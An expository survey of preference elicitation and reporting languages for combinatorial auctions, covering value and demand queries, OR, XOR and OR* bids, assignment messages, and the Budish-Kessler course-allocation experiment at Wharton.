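A valuation can have interactions of every size and still be easy to learn. Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, study valuations that can be written as a formula in which each item appears only once. The formula can add values together (SUM), take the highest (MAX), or add them only if none is missing (ALL). For example, a traveller might need both a flight and a hotel for each destination (ALL) and want only the best trip (MAX).

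Questions about single items and pairs are enough to work out a valuation formula that uses only SUM and MAX. Suppose a student values two sections of Statistics at 40 and 30, and Programming at 50. The two sections together are worth 40, the higher of their values, so a MAX connects them. Either section together with Programming is worth the sum of their separate values, so a SUM connects Programming to the sections. Her valuation is therefore MAX(section 1, section 2) + Programming.

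For larger formulas, the administrator links two items whenever the pair is worth only as much as the better one. If the resulting network falls into separate parts, the last step of the formula adds the parts together. If the network is connected, the last step is a MAX. He repeats this for each part. With 25 interchangeable sections, this takes 325 questions, even though the valuation has 33,554,431 non-zero interaction terms. Adding ALL makes the procedure more complicated, but the number of questions still grows only with the square of the number of items. Zinkevich and colleagues also extend their results to operations such as "the best three", which would cover a student with time for only a few courses.

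These procedures are sensitive to errors too. Zinkevich and colleagues guarantee that if a valuation is always within δ of a formula with SUM and MAX, the predicted value of a bundle of b items is off by less than 6δb + δ. For five courses and a δ of 5, this bound is 155, more than the student's value for her whole schedule of three. Typical errors may be much smaller.

Other valuations have no negative interaction terms, so a bundle is worth the total value of the tasks it makes possible. For example, a company might be able to make several medicines, each requiring a set of patents. The auctioneer first asks what all the items are worth together. He then removes items one at a time, putting an item back if the remaining ones would be worthless without it. After he has tried every item, only the items for one task remain. He subtracts that task's value from later answers and looks for the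 next task.

If a company can use 25 patents to make three medicines that each need ten of them, learning its values for every bundle takes at most 76 questions. Asking about every bundle of up to ten patents would take 7,119,515. The method works only without substitutes, which add negative terms to the valuation and could make a bundle appear worthless even if it contains all the patents for a valuable medicine. With two companies whose valuations have no substitutes, a fast algorithm can find the efficient allocation. But if two people have valuations given by formulas with SUM, MAX and ALL, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than half of the highest possible total value, even when the auctioneer knows both formulas.

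An auctioneer may not know which kind of valuation a bidder has. *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (Santi, Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) proves that if two classes of valuation are each easy to learn from value queries, so is their union. The auctioneer can run both learning procedures and, if they produce different valuations, ask about a bundle on which the two disagree. The answer rules out at least one valuation.

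### Asking with prices

Demand queries can get more out of each answer. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, start from algorithms that learn an unknown function by asking for its values and by checking guesses. To check a guess, the algorithm presents a complete draft of the function and gets either confirmation or an example of a mistake. People can't easily check a draft of their entire valuation, so Lahaie and Parkes use prices instead:

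1. The auctioneer runs a learning algorithm for each person until it has a draft of everyone's valuation.
2. He calculates the best allocation for the drafts, along with bundle prices at which each person should want the bundle he proposes for them.
3. He asks each person whether they would prefer another bundle at those prices.
4. If nobody would, the allocation is efficient and he stops. If someone would, the draft must be wrong about the proposed bundle or the preferred one. He asks for both values, corrects the draft and continues.

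The auctioneer can often stop long before its drafts of people's valuations are accurate, because the drafts only need to be good enough to settle the allocation. Suppose a person's valuation lists 30 bundles, and any other bundle is worth as much as the best listed bundle inside it. With 25 items, Lahaie and Parkes's method needs at most 30 corrections and roughly 800 value questions to learn this valuation completely. If the valuation instead has 30 non-zero interaction terms of any size, the guaranteed maximum is about 372,000 value questions, around 1 per cent of the number of bundles.

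This doesn't contradict Nisan and Segal, because the number of questions depends on the length of the description, and most valuations have no short description. Lahaie and Parkes point out that a bidder could also send her whole description in one message. The advantage of asking questions is that she doesn't have to know how to write her preferences in the auctioneer's format.

The kind of price matters. Blum and colleagues show that prices for single items can leave the auctioneer searching for a long time, even if both bidders have short lists of bundles. In their example, the items form a square grid, and one bidder is satisfied by any complete row and the other by any complete column. Every row shares an item with every column, so the auctioneer cannot satisfy both with a row and a column. A coin is then tossed for each item, and the auctioneer does not see the results. The row bidder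 would also be satisfied by all the heads together, and the column bidder by all the tails. Unless the coins fall in an unusual way, only these two bundles satisfy both bidders.

A value question about a bundle without a complete row reveals something about the heads only if every missing item is a tail. Each row is missing at least one item, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 2^√m. Blum and colleagues prove that the auctioneer needs at least about 2^√m/2 value questions on average. They prove a similar exponential lower bound when he can also ask what bidders would buy at given item prices. With bundle prices, he could charge the row bidder 1 for any bundle with a complete row and nothing for the rest. She would then choose a bundle that includes all the heads, and he could use value questions to remove any extra items.

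The lower bound on the number of value questions is half a million for 400 items but only about 14 for 25 items, so this example doesn't show that small allocations are difficult. Even with 400 items, each bidder could report her list, which has only 21 bundles, so the difficulty comes from limiting her to certain kinds of questions.

Blum and colleagues also give cases where finding an efficient allocation takes far fewer questions than learning the valuations. Suppose a person is satisfied by any bundle of at least a certain size, except for one bundle of that size. With 25 items, finding the exception can take more than five million value questions. But if two people have valuations of this kind, about nine questions are enough to find an efficient allocation. The auctioneer finds the size by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, then finds two bundles of that size that satisfy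 the first person. Whatever the second person's exception is, for at least one of these bundles it is efficient to give that bundle to the first person and the remaining items to the second.

Random guesses can also work well when people care only about small bundles. Suppose two people each have a list of wanted bundles, none with more than three items, and each gets the value of the best one they receive. If the auctioneer divides the items by tossing a coin for each, there is at least a 1 in 64 chance that both people get the wanted bundles they would have in an efficient allocation. Trying about 300 random divisions, with two value questions for each, finds an efficient allocation with 99 per cent probability, however many items there are.

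Ascending auctions ask bidders what they would buy as prices gradually rise. Blumrosen and Nisan show in *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions* that with general valuations, these auctions can't always find an efficient allocation unless they both allow a bundle's price to differ from the sum of its item prices and charge different bidders different prices. They argue that this justifies the more complicated ascending auctions that some economists and computer scientists have proposed, but the result doesn't show that simpler auctions do badly with typical bidders.

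### How much the worst case matters

A procedure might need billions of numbers for a few strange valuations but work well for the ones people actually have. To allow for this, Nisan and Segal treat valuations as random and count only the average amount of communication. They prove that if one person's valuation may depend on another's, there are probability distributions for which this average still grows exponentially with the number of items whenever the auctioneer wants more than 1/n of the highest total value on average, where n is the number of people. They also prove that for two people with independent valuations, some distributions require exponential communication to achieve 99.5 per cent of the highest average total.

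They don't claim that such distributions are realistic, so the result doesn't establish whether efficient allocation would be hard for a typical group of students or bidders. They think anyone who proposes an auction should identify the valuations for which it works well.

Hudson and Sandholm had earlier measured typical performance in simulations. Their auctioneer keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each bundle and tightens these bounds after every answer. Free disposal is essential to the tightening, because it implies that a bundle is worth at most as much as any bundle that contains it.

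Suppose he learns that the student in the course table values Statistics and Programming together at 110, and her classmate values Econometrics at 30. Giving them these courses is worth 140. He also learns that the student values Statistics and Econometrics together at 60, and the classmate values Programming and Econometrics together at 75. So Statistics alone is worth at most 60 to the student, and Programming alone is worth at most 75 to the classmate. Giving the student only Statistics and the classmate the other two courses is therefore worth at most 60 + 75 = 135. The same limit applies to giving the student Statistics and Econometrics and the classmate Programming. He can rule out both allocations without asking the student about Statistics alone or the classmate about Programming alone.

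Hudson and Sandholm generated valuations by going through the bundles in random order and giving each a random value within the range that the earlier values allowed. These valuations included both complements and substitutes. They tried several ways of choosing questions, averaging over ten simulated auctions for each size. Asking about bundles chosen at random from all of them required nearly every value. With two bidders and ten items, choosing at random only from bundles that could still be part of an efficient allocation took 361 questions on average, less than 18 per cent of the 2,046 needed for two complete reports. This share fell as they added items.

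Some rules that seemed smarter did worse. One was to always ask about the bundle that appeared in the most remaining allocations. Depending on how ties were broken, it required either every question or about half of them. Mixing in comparison questions helped a little. If a comparison takes a tenth as much effort as a value, the average effort for ten items falls from 361 to 324.

The results show that an auctioneer can avoid asking many questions even when valuations have no simple structure. But the number of questions a bidder has to answer matters more to her than the share of information she reveals. Two complete reports for 25 items contain about 67 million values, so if the share fell to 1 per cent, the bidders would still have to answer about 670,000 questions. To get back to 361 questions, the share would have to fall to about 0.0005 per cent. The simulations stopped at ten items,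 so we can't tell from them whether it falls that quickly.

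## Languages for reporting the value of bundles

In many allocation systems, each person submits a report in a form the administrator has chosen in advance, instead of answering a series of questions. This form is called the *reporting language*, or the bidding language in an auction. Ideally, people could state any valuation in it and state common ones briefly, but these two goals conflict.

A report with one number per item is brief, but it can't show how the value of one item depends on the others. Listing a value for every bundle captures these interactions, but the list is far too long. Milgrom (2017), in *Assignment Messages and Exchanges*, gives the example of FCC Auction 66, which offered 1,132 spectrum licences. A full report would have contained about 2^1,132 values, a number with 341 digits.

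No language can have a short report for every valuation, because different valuations need different reports, just as they needed different transcripts in Nisan and Segal's proof. Designers can only choose which valuations get short reports. For example, a hospital that has ten openings for new doctors and has interviewed 50 candidates could hire any of about 13 billion groups. As Milgrom describes, the US matching programme asks the hospital only for its number of openings and a ranking of the candidates. This report is short, but the hospital can't use it to say that it wants two particular candidates only as a pair.

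The auctioneer must also be able to use the reports to find a good allocation. In *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*, Nisan imagines a language in which each bidder submits a computer program that calculates the value of any bundle. Bidders could state every reasonable valuation briefly, but he sees no hope of finding a good allocation from such reports.

### OR bids and XOR bids

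The standard languages use *atomic bids*, each of which names a bundle and a price. An atomic bid of 110 on Statistics and Programming offers 110 for any bundle that contains both courses and nothing for any other bundle. The languages differ in how they combine several atomic bids from the same person.

With *OR bids*, a person can win any number of her bids, as long as no two of them include the same item. The value of a bundle is therefore the highest total of non-overlapping bids inside it. With *XOR bids*, she can win at most one bid, so the value of a bundle is the highest single bid inside it.

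Suppose the student in the course table first bids 40 for Statistics, 50 for Programming and 35 for Econometrics, and then adds a fourth bid of 110 for Statistics and Programming together. The auctioneer would calculate these values for the larger bundles:

| Bundle | True value | OR, three bids | XOR, three bids | OR, four bids | XOR, four bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 110 | 90 | 50 | 110 | 110 |
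| SE | 60 | 75 | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| PE | 85 | 85 | 50 | 85 | 50 |
| SPE | 115 | 125 | 50 | 145 | 110 |

With OR, the fourth bid corrects the value of Statistics and Programming but makes the value of the full schedule less accurate, because the student can now win that bid together with her bid of 35 for Econometrics. More bids can't fix this, since an extra OR bid can raise the value of a bundle but never lower it. Nisan notes that OR bids can represent exactly those valuations in which two separate bundles are never worth less together than apart. This student regards Statistics and Econometrics as substitutes, so OR bids can't represent her valuation.

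The error matters when she competes with her additive classmate, who values the courses at 45, 45 and 30. Giving her all three courses appears to be worth 145, while the efficient allocation appears to be worth 110 + 30 = 140. She would therefore get all three, which are worth only 115 to her, and would pay 145 if winners pay their bids.

XOR bids avoid this problem. An honest XOR bidder never overstates the value of a bundle, and she can state any valuation with free disposal by bidding on every bundle. The student needs all seven bids, because each bundle is worth more to her than any smaller bundle inside it.

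The weakness of XOR is that some valuations take many bids to state. The classmate can state his additive valuation with three OR bids, but he needs seven XOR bids, since every extra course raises the value of his schedule. With m items, an additive valuation takes m OR bids and 2^m − 1 XOR bids. A student who has time for only one course needs one XOR bid per course, but she can't state her valuation with OR bids at all.

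### Combining OR and XOR

People can avoid many of these difficulties by using both rules in one report. In *OR-of-XOR* bids, a person sorts her atomic bids into groups. She can win bids from several groups, but at most one from each. A student who values two sections of Statistics at 40 and 30, and Programming at 50, puts the two sections in one group and Programming in another. She needs three bids, compared with five in plain XOR.

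This form also suits a student who has time for any two of 25 courses, each worth 1 to her. She writes two identical groups, each with a bid of 1 on every course, or 50 bids in all. Plain XOR would take 325 bids, one for each course and each pair. She can't state this preference with pair terms, as an earlier example showed.

Nisan shows that the same method works for any valuation of m interchangeable items in which each extra item is worth less than the one before, using at most m² bids. If the first course is worth 50, the second 30 and the third 10, the student writes one group of bids at each price. Any two courses are then worth 50 + 30 = 80. The method fails if the values rise. If the first course were worth 10 and the second 50, the auctioneer would match a single course to the student's bid in the second group and value it at 50 instead of 10.

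OR-of-XOR reports require far more bids than necessary for a telephone company that wants licences in ten regions, values each at 1, and can use either band A or band B but not both. In an *XOR-of-OR* report, the company lists ten bids for the band-A licences and ten for the band-B licences, and it can win bids from only one list. This takes 20 bids, compared with 2,046 in OR-of-XOR.

If the company put a band-A bid and a band-B bid in different groups, it could win both, and the auctioneer would overvalue the combination. All the band-A and band-B bids therefore have to be in the same group. The company can win only one bid from a group, so it needs a separate bid for each of the 1,023 sets of band-A licences and each of the 1,023 sets of band-B licences.

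Nisan proves that XOR-of-OR needs exponentially many bids to state that a bidder can use only a limited number of items, if that limit grows with the square root of m.

Lehmann and colleagues show that if every atomic bid is for a single item, an OR-of-XOR report always satisfies the gross substitutes condition. They also show that, under the same restriction, XOR-of-OR reports produce exactly the XOS class, whose name stands for "XOR of OR of singletons".

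### Dummy items

*OR\** bids (pronounced "OR-star") are OR bids with one addition. Each person can include *dummy items* in her bids, which are imaginary, have no value and belong only to her. There is one of each, so she can't win two bids that contain the same dummy item. This lets her rule out exactly the combinations she doesn't want. The student can state her whole valuation with six bids and one dummy item, d:

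| Bid on | Price |
|---|---|
| P | 50 |
| S and d | 40 |
| E and d | 35 |
| S, E and d | 60 |
| S, P and d | 110 |
| S, P and E | 115 |

The separate bids on Statistics and Econometrics both contain d, so she can't win them together, and the pair is correctly valued at 60. She can still win Programming and Econometrics together for 50 + 35 = 85. For all three courses, the highest total is the last bid of 115, because the bid of 110 for Statistics and Programming now rules out the bid of 35 for Econometrics.

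XOR is the special case of OR* in which every bid contains the same dummy item. Nisan proves that OR* can express any combination of ORs and XORs without using more atomic bids. He admits that dummy items may not be intuitive, and suggests that bidders could mark which of their bids exclude each other and the software could add the dummy items.

The next table shows how many bids are enough for some valuations of 20 items.

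| Valuation | OR | XOR | OR-of-XOR | OR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item adds 1 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 20 |
| Any one item is worth 1, and more add nothing | Impossible | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Each of up to two items adds 1 | Impossible | 210 | 40 | 40 |
| Ten items of type A or ten of type B, each adding 1 | Impossible | 2,046 | 2,046 | 20 |
| Any ten or more items are worth 1 | Impossible | 184,756 | 184,756 | 184,756 |

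The last row shows a valuation that is easy to describe in a sentence but long in all these languages. A bundle of ten items is worth 1 and every smaller bundle is worth nothing. No combination of bids on smaller bundles can produce the right value, so each of the 184,756 bundles of ten needs its own bid.

Shorter reports can also be harder to interpret. To find the value of a bundle under XOR, a computer only has to find the highest bid whose items are all in the bundle. Under OR or OR*, it has to find the set of non-overlapping bids within the bundle that has the highest total, which is NP-hard in general. Nisan thinks this is acceptable because the auctioneer already has to solve the same kind of problem to allocate the items. After solving it, the auctioneer can show a bidder which of her bids make up the value of her bundle.

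### Formulas with prices

In OR and XOR bids, the auctioneer can count each item towards only one winning bid. This is awkward if an item is useful for several purposes at once. Boutilier and Hoos, in *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions*, describe a bidder who wants a machine and four raw materials. The materials are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to her if she has the machine, and nothing otherwise. An OR bidder can't win both "machine and material 1" and "machine and material 2", because both bids include the machine, so she has to bid on the machine with every possible set of materials. That takes 15 bids, and with ten materials it would take 1,023.

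Boutilier and Hoos propose a language in which bidders write logical formulas and attach prices to any part of them. There are three ways to join two parts, and a joined formula can have a price of its own:

- **AND** adds the values of both parts, plus the formula's own price if the bidder gets both.
- **OR** adds the values of both parts, plus the formula's own price if she gets at least one.
- **XOR** counts only the more valuable part, plus the formula's own price if she gets at least one.

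An item can count towards several parts of the same formula, so the bidder with the machine needs only four short clauses, one for each material. A list of interaction terms would be equally short here, since each material forms a pair with the machine. But a formula can also be short when the list of interaction terms is long. For example, a bidder's shipment might fit into either two standard containers, A and B, or one large one, C. Shipping it is worth 50 to her, and the convenience of the large container is worth 5 more. She attaches a price of 50 to "(A and B) or C" and a price of 5 to C. The two standard containers are then worth 50, and the large one is worth 55 with or without the others.

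The student can also write her valuation as a formula, using the two plans that placed it at level 2 of Feige and colleagues' hierarchy. She joins the plans with XOR and prices Programming separately because it is worth 50 in both. The formula needs six prices in total.

Boutilier's follow-up paper, *Solving Concisely Expressed Combinatorial Auction Problems*, adds an operator for "at least k of these". A bidder could use it to state the last valuation in the table above with a single price. Boutilier also shows that the auctioneer can search for the best allocation without first turning the formulas into long lists of bids. In simulated auctions with 30 bids and 30, 60 or 100 items, the search took 0.15 to 0.24 seconds on average, compared with 0.99 to 1.47 seconds for the equivalent lists. The bids were randomly generated, so these times don't show how often real bidders' preferences have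 short formulas.

### Assignment messages

Milgrom's *assignment messages* restrict what bidders can express so that reports are short and always describe substitutes. A bidder submits a list of lines, each with an item and its value, and can cap how many lines from a group may count. The auctioneer values a bundle by matching its items to lines to get the highest total the caps allow.

A student can express the preference "at most one of these k" by putting a cap of 1 on a group of k lines. Suppose she lists two sections of Statistics at 40 and 30, Programming at 50 and Econometrics at 35, with a cap of 1 on the two Statistics sections and a cap of 2 on the whole list. All four seats together are worth 50 + 40 = 90 to her. The four values and two caps determine the value of all 15 nonempty bundles.

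An item can also appear in several lines. Suppose another student needs one course for a quantitative requirement and one as an elective. She values Statistics at 40 for the requirement and 25 as an elective, and Programming at 50 and 30. With a cap of 1 on each purpose, the two courses are worth 75 together, because she does best by using Programming for the requirement and Statistics as the elective.

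When caps apply to groups of different items, any two groups must either have no lines in common or lie one inside the other, like the branches of a tree. Without this rule, the student who needs four credits, from either the two-credit courses A and B or the four-credit course C, could report her valuation with a cap of 1 on A and C and another on B and C. Both groups include C, but neither lies inside the other, and her valuation fails the gross substitutes condition. Milgrom proves that caps that form a tree always produce valuations that satisfy the condition, and that any other arrangement of caps allows some valuation that fails it.

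Assignment messages cannot represent every gross substitutes valuation. Fichtl (2021), in *On the Expressiveness of Assignment Messages*, proves this using a property that all assignment messages share. Suppose a bidder has two favourite bundles at the same prices, and no favourite bundle has fewer items. Then we can pair up the items that are in only one of the bundles so that swapping any pair between them leaves two favourite bundles. Economists had already found a gross substitutes valuation without this property, so no assignment message can represent it. Fichtl notes that bidders can state every gross substitutes valuation, including those over several units of each item, in the language of the product-mix auction, a sealed-bid format designed by the economist Paul Klemperer.

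Assignment messages exclude complements by design, so the student can't report the bonus of 20 for taking Statistics and Programming together. The patent *System for configuration and implementation of an assignment auction or exchange* (Milgrom and Goldband, 2014) lets bidders add a fixed cost to a group of bids, which can express some complements. If the auctioneer subtracts this cost from the value of any bundle that uses the group, the student could bid 60 for Statistics and 70 for Programming with a fixed cost of 20. The courses would then be worth 40 and 50 alone and 110 together, because the fixed cost is subtracted only once.

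### When nobody bids on a bundle

A language that lets people report a value for every package is of limited use if they don't have the time or permission to report them all. Auctioneers can cap the number of package bids or choose the packages themselves. Even without such limits, most of Scheffel and colleagues' bidders concentrated on a few packages. An XOR bidder who submitted 500 bids in an auction of 18 licences would cover less than 0.2 per cent of the possible packages.

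The rules of the language then determine the values assigned to bundles without bids. Under XOR, such a bundle gets the value of the best bid inside it, or zero if there is none. Suppose the student may submit only three XOR bids and uses them for her three most valuable schedules: 115 for all three courses, 110 for Statistics and Programming, and 85 for Programming and Econometrics. If only her classmate competes with her, she still gets Statistics and Programming, as she should. If the third student, who would pay 80 for Programming, also takes part, the first student should get Econometrics instead, for a total of 160. But her bids imply that Econometrics alone is worth nothing, so the auctioneer gives both remaining courses to the classmate, for a total of 155.

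Missing reports can also lead to overvaluation. Under OR, a bundle without its own bid is valued at the sum of the best separate bids. In languages with interaction terms, an omitted term counts as zero. XOR is safer for the bidder because it never commits her to more than she has offered for one bundle. But she may miss out on items she wanted, which lowers the total value if nobody else values them as much.

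In business, a popular alternative is to let bidders state rules that apply to many bundles at once. According to Lahaie (2007), in *A Modular Framework for Multi-Agent Preference Elicitation*, companies would rather specify volume discounts and side constraints than submit many package bids. *Compact bidding languages and supplier selection for markets with economies of scale and scope* proposes a language of this kind for auctions in which suppliers compete to sell. Suppliers can offer discounts or markups on a buyer's total spending or on selected sets of items, and attach conditions to them. For example, a supplier of 20 components could give 20 prices and a 5 per cent discount on orders above $100,000. With those 22 numbers, the supplier would price more than a million possible orders.

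Rules like this let bidders write less. Parkes points out that a well-designed language can reduce the effort of sending bids but not the effort of working out what bundles are worth. Lahaie adds that Nisan's comparison measures how long a report is, not how hard it is for a person to translate her preferences into it. The six OR* bids for the course table are brief, but finding them takes some ingenuity.

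Languages designed for ordinary users therefore tend to allow only a few kinds of interaction, and nobody can tell from the reports whether the other kinds are absent or users had no way to report them. Course Match, for example, accepts adjustments only for pairs of courses, so the student could not report the further loss of 15 from taking all three.

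## What students reported in a course-allocation experiment

In 2011, the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School was deciding whether to replace its course auction. Budish and Kessler ran an experiment there, reported in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (2016), in which business students entered values for courses and then chose between pairs of complete schedules. Researchers need a second source of information, such as these choices, to find out what a restricted reporting language leaves out about the same people's preferences.

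### The mechanism and its language

The students tried *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, a procedure Budish had proposed for allocating bundles without money. In this procedure, which is at the core of Course Match, a computer sets course prices and buys each student the schedule she ranks highest among those she can afford. Each student in the experiment had a budget of 5,000 points plus a small random amount.

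The random amounts break ties. If two students both want the last seat in a course most and each has exactly 5,000 points, either both can afford it or neither can. If one of them has 5,001, only that student can afford the seat at a price of 5,001.

Prices that match demand to seats exactly may not exist, but *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) explains that some prices always come close if no two budgets are equal. The error is measured by squaring each course's surplus or shortage of seats and adding up the squares. The best prices keep this sum to at most half the product of the number of courses and the largest number a student may take. With 25 courses and five per student, the limit is 62.5, which would allow 15 courses to be two seats out. This guarantee doesn't require courses to be substitutes, unlike the guarantee of exact item prices in a market with money. Over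 the experiment's eight sessions, the computer's prices left ten seats empty in courses with a positive price and overfilled courses by two students in total.

In a large school, one student's report has almost no effect on prices, so reporting honestly is close to the best she can do. The instructions compared reporting to sending someone to the supermarket with your food budget and a list of what you like. Using real students' preferences, *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) finds simple ways some could still gain by misreporting, and proposes a change that removes most of them.

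Students gave any course that interested them a value from 1 to 100. They could then add an *adjustment*, positive or negative, for any pair of courses. A schedule's value was the sum of its courses' values and any adjustments for pairs in it. This language describes interactions only between pairs of courses, unlike OR and XOR bids, which put prices on whole bundles.

The student in the course table could enter her values for the three single courses, with adjustments of +20 for Statistics and Programming and −15 for Statistics and Econometrics. The computer would then overvalue Statistics, Programming and Econometrics together, as the pairwise model did in the Writing example, and choose them over Statistics, Programming and Writing. She could correct this by entering −30 instead of −15 for Statistics and Econometrics. But the computer would then value Statistics, Econometrics and Writing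 at 63 instead of the correct 78, and rank them below Programming and Writing, which are worth 68.

### How the experiment worked

Budish and Kessler ran the experiment with 132 MBA students, in sessions of 14 to 19 people. They gave the students a list of 25 course sections with three to five seats each, and asked them to imagine choosing five courses for their last term. Each student used both the new mechanism and a shortened version of Wharton's existing auction, in which students bid points for individual courses. Half the sessions began with the auction.

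In the new mechanism, students had ten minutes to enter their values. At any time they could look at the ten schedules that the computer ranked highest for them and change their values if the list looked wrong.

After using both systems, students saw up to 19 pairs of schedules. For each pair, they chose the schedule they preferred and rated the preference as strong, moderate or slight, with no option to report indifference. Some pairs compared a student's schedule from the new mechanism with her schedule from the auction. Others compared her schedule with another student's, or with the one she would have received with a budget 10 or 30 per cent larger or smaller.

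Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the students' true preferences, reasoning that choosing between two schedules is much easier than describing preferences over the roughly 50,000 possible ones. If a choice conflicted with the ranking the computer had calculated from the student's report, they counted a *contradiction*.

Goeree and colleagues assigned each bidder's values in their spectrum experiment. Doing so in the course-allocation experiment would have defeated its purpose, because students told that two courses were worth 20 more together could have typed in 20.

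### What the students entered

With 25 courses there are 300 pairs, but students adjusted very few of them.

| Entries per student | Average | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses with a value above zero | 12.45 | 12 | 24 |
| All adjustments | 1.08 | 0 | 10 |
| Positive adjustments (complements) | 0.55 | 0 | 10 |
| Negative adjustments (substitutes) | 0.53 | 0 | 6 |

The reports nevertheless agreed with most of the choices, especially when students felt strongly.

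| Choices included | Number | Reports agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,661 | 84.4% |
| Moderate or strong preference | 1,400 | 87.6% |
| Strong preference | 735 | 92.1% |

In the typical contradiction, the value the computer calculated from the student's reports was 38 points, or about 13 per cent, higher for the rejected schedule than for the chosen one. This gap measures how far her reported numbers would have had to change to match her choice, not how much she would have lost by getting the wrong schedule.

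The contradiction rate of 15.6 per cent is a share of comparisons, but later papers sometimes present it as a share of students. Soumalias and colleagues, for example, write that about 16 per cent of students would have preferred another schedule. The share of students with at least one contradiction was 75.4 per cent. That is less surprising given that each student made about 13 comparisons. If every comparison had had the same independent 15.6 per cent chance of a contradiction, nearly nine in ten students would have had at least one.

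Some contradictions probably came from mistakes in the choices and not in the reports. The 115 students who received different schedules from the two systems chose between them twice, in the first and last questions, with the left and right sides swapped. Seventeen chose differently the second time. If mistakes are independent and equally likely both times, students erred in about 8 per cent of answers. This rate may be too high for the other comparisons, since a student's own two schedules were often similar, but it suggests that the reports were somewhat more accurate than 84.4 per cent.

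### Where reports and choices disagreed

Students had the most trouble reporting how much more they liked one course than another. Suppose one schedule contains a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth choices, and another contains her second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. The first schedule is better course by course, so her ranking of the courses is enough to rank the schedules. But if one schedule has her first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth choices and the other has her third to seventh, the better schedule depends on how much more she likes her favourites.

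Leaving out schedules with adjustments, Budish and Kessler found contradictions in about 32 per cent of comparisons where the ranking depended on amounts and about 11 per cent of the rest, a gap of 21 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because comparisons that depend on amounts tend to involve schedules closer in reported value. When the researchers allowed for this difference in value, the gap fell to 15 points, which is still large.

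Only 87 comparisons included a schedule with an adjustment. About ten of these produced contradictions, a rate 4 percentage points lower than in the other comparisons. With so few cases, the difference isn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 11 points lower to 3 points higher. Students seem to have used adjustments reasonably well. But they chose which pairs to adjust, presumably those they felt sure about, so the result doesn't show how accurately they would have judged other pairs.

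To look for preferences that the language couldn't express, Budish and Kessler asked the Wharton committee in charge of the redesign what students cared about. The committee named *balanced* schedules, which have at least one class on every day from Monday to Thursday, and *contiguous* schedules, which have at most one gap of an hour and a half on any day.

Pair adjustments can't represent balance properly. Suppose every course meets either on Mondays and Wednesdays or on Tuesdays and Thursdays. A student could add 10 points for every pair of courses from different groups. A schedule with one course from the first group and four from the second would then earn 40 points, while one with two from the first and three from the second would earn 60, although both are balanced. If she liked six courses in each group, she would also have to enter 36 adjustments.

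When only the schedule with the lower reported value had one of these features, contradictions were 6 points more likely. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level and shrinks to 3 points if slight preferences don't count as contradictions. Balance alone had a larger and clearer effect of 15 points, but that estimate is based on just 15 contradictions.

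### Did better schedules result?

Budish and Kessler compared the two systems in two ways, using the students' direct choices and using the values they had reported.

| Basis of comparison | Prefer new mechanism | Prefer auction | Same schedule from both | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choices | 56 | 42 | 17 | 17 |
| Reported values | 79 | 35 | 17 | 1 |

Students' choices favoured the new mechanism only narrowly. If neither system were better, a lead this large for the new one would occur about 9 per cent of the time. More students preferred the new mechanism in six of the eight sessions, and the other two were tied. It also caused less envy. Measured by direct choices, 40 students envied fewer classmates under the new mechanism and 23 envied fewer under the auction. Measured by reported values, the figures were 35 and 4.

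The difference between the two rows of the table suggests that students lose a good part of the benefit through reporting mistakes, but it probably overstates the loss. The computer picks the schedule with the highest reported value within a student's budget. If she accidentally gives a course 90 points instead of 60, she is more likely to get that course, and her schedule also gets a higher value when the researchers evaluate it with the same numbers. Budish and Kessler therefore treat the 79 to 35 result as an upper bound on what more accurate reports could achieve.

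In Budish and Kessler's survey, average satisfaction with the schedule was 4.67 out of 7 for the new system and 5.00 for the auction. Ease of use scored 4.79 for the new system and 4.68 for the auction. Neither difference was statistically significant. Wharton's *Course Match User Manual* (2020) describes the results more favourably, stating that students were more satisfied with their schedules under the new system and found it easier to use.

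### Why most students made no adjustments

Most students' preferences may have been nearly additive. The setting made this more likely than it would be in a real term. The computer already accounted for timetable clashes and multiple sections of the same course, so students didn't need to report these substitutes. Everyone had to take five courses, so total workload varied less than it normally would. Students were also told to ignore prerequisites and major requirements, which are common reasons for wanting two courses together.

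An additive report can also rank schedules correctly when preferences aren't additive, as it does for the seven bundles in the course table. So a student's courses may interact even if the student's reports and choices agree perfectly.

Another explanation for the median of zero adjustments is that students didn't spend enough time on the task. Considering all 300 pairs in ten minutes would leave two seconds for each, and no time to value the courses themselves. Even 12 courses form 66 pairs. The instructions recommended valuing at least 12 courses, and the median student valued exactly 12, but the instructions set no target for adjustments. Soumalias and colleagues take the median of zero as a sign of cognitive limits, unless students' preferences really are close to additive.

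The students also had little to gain from effort. Wharton wouldn't let their decisions affect their real courses, and the only payment was two $250 prizes per session, given to randomly chosen participants. Budish and Kessler argue that this makes their main conclusion safer, because careless answers would add random noise, making reports look less accurate and the two systems look more alike. This argument seems sound for the comparison of the two systems, but carelessness would also lower the number of adjustments, so the experiment probably understates how many interactions students would report if their real schedules were at stake.

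The third explanation is that pairwise adjustments were poorly suited to expressing students' preferences. A student who wants at most one of five finance courses has to enter ten negative adjustments. Nobody in the experiment entered more than six, which is just enough to do this for four courses. *Paired Course and Dorm Allocation* (2025) gives the example of a student who wants two courses with problem sets and exams, one course with a project and one creative course for fun. Whether she wants another project course depends on the rest of her schedule.

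The experiment can't separate these explanations, because all the students used the same language under the same conditions. The timetable results give some support to the third. The difficulty with amounts also matters, because an adjustment is an amount. A student may be sure that two courses go well together without knowing whether that is worth 10 points or 40. The average of 1.08 is therefore a poor estimate of how often courses are complements or substitutes.

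Adjustments for sets of any size would have let students express every possible ranking, but the Wharton committee rejected them as too complicated. The experiment did not test this judgement, since no group tried larger sets. Students made little use of pair adjustments, which makes the judgement plausible, but a student who ignores pairs might still use a simpler tool such as "at most one of these five".

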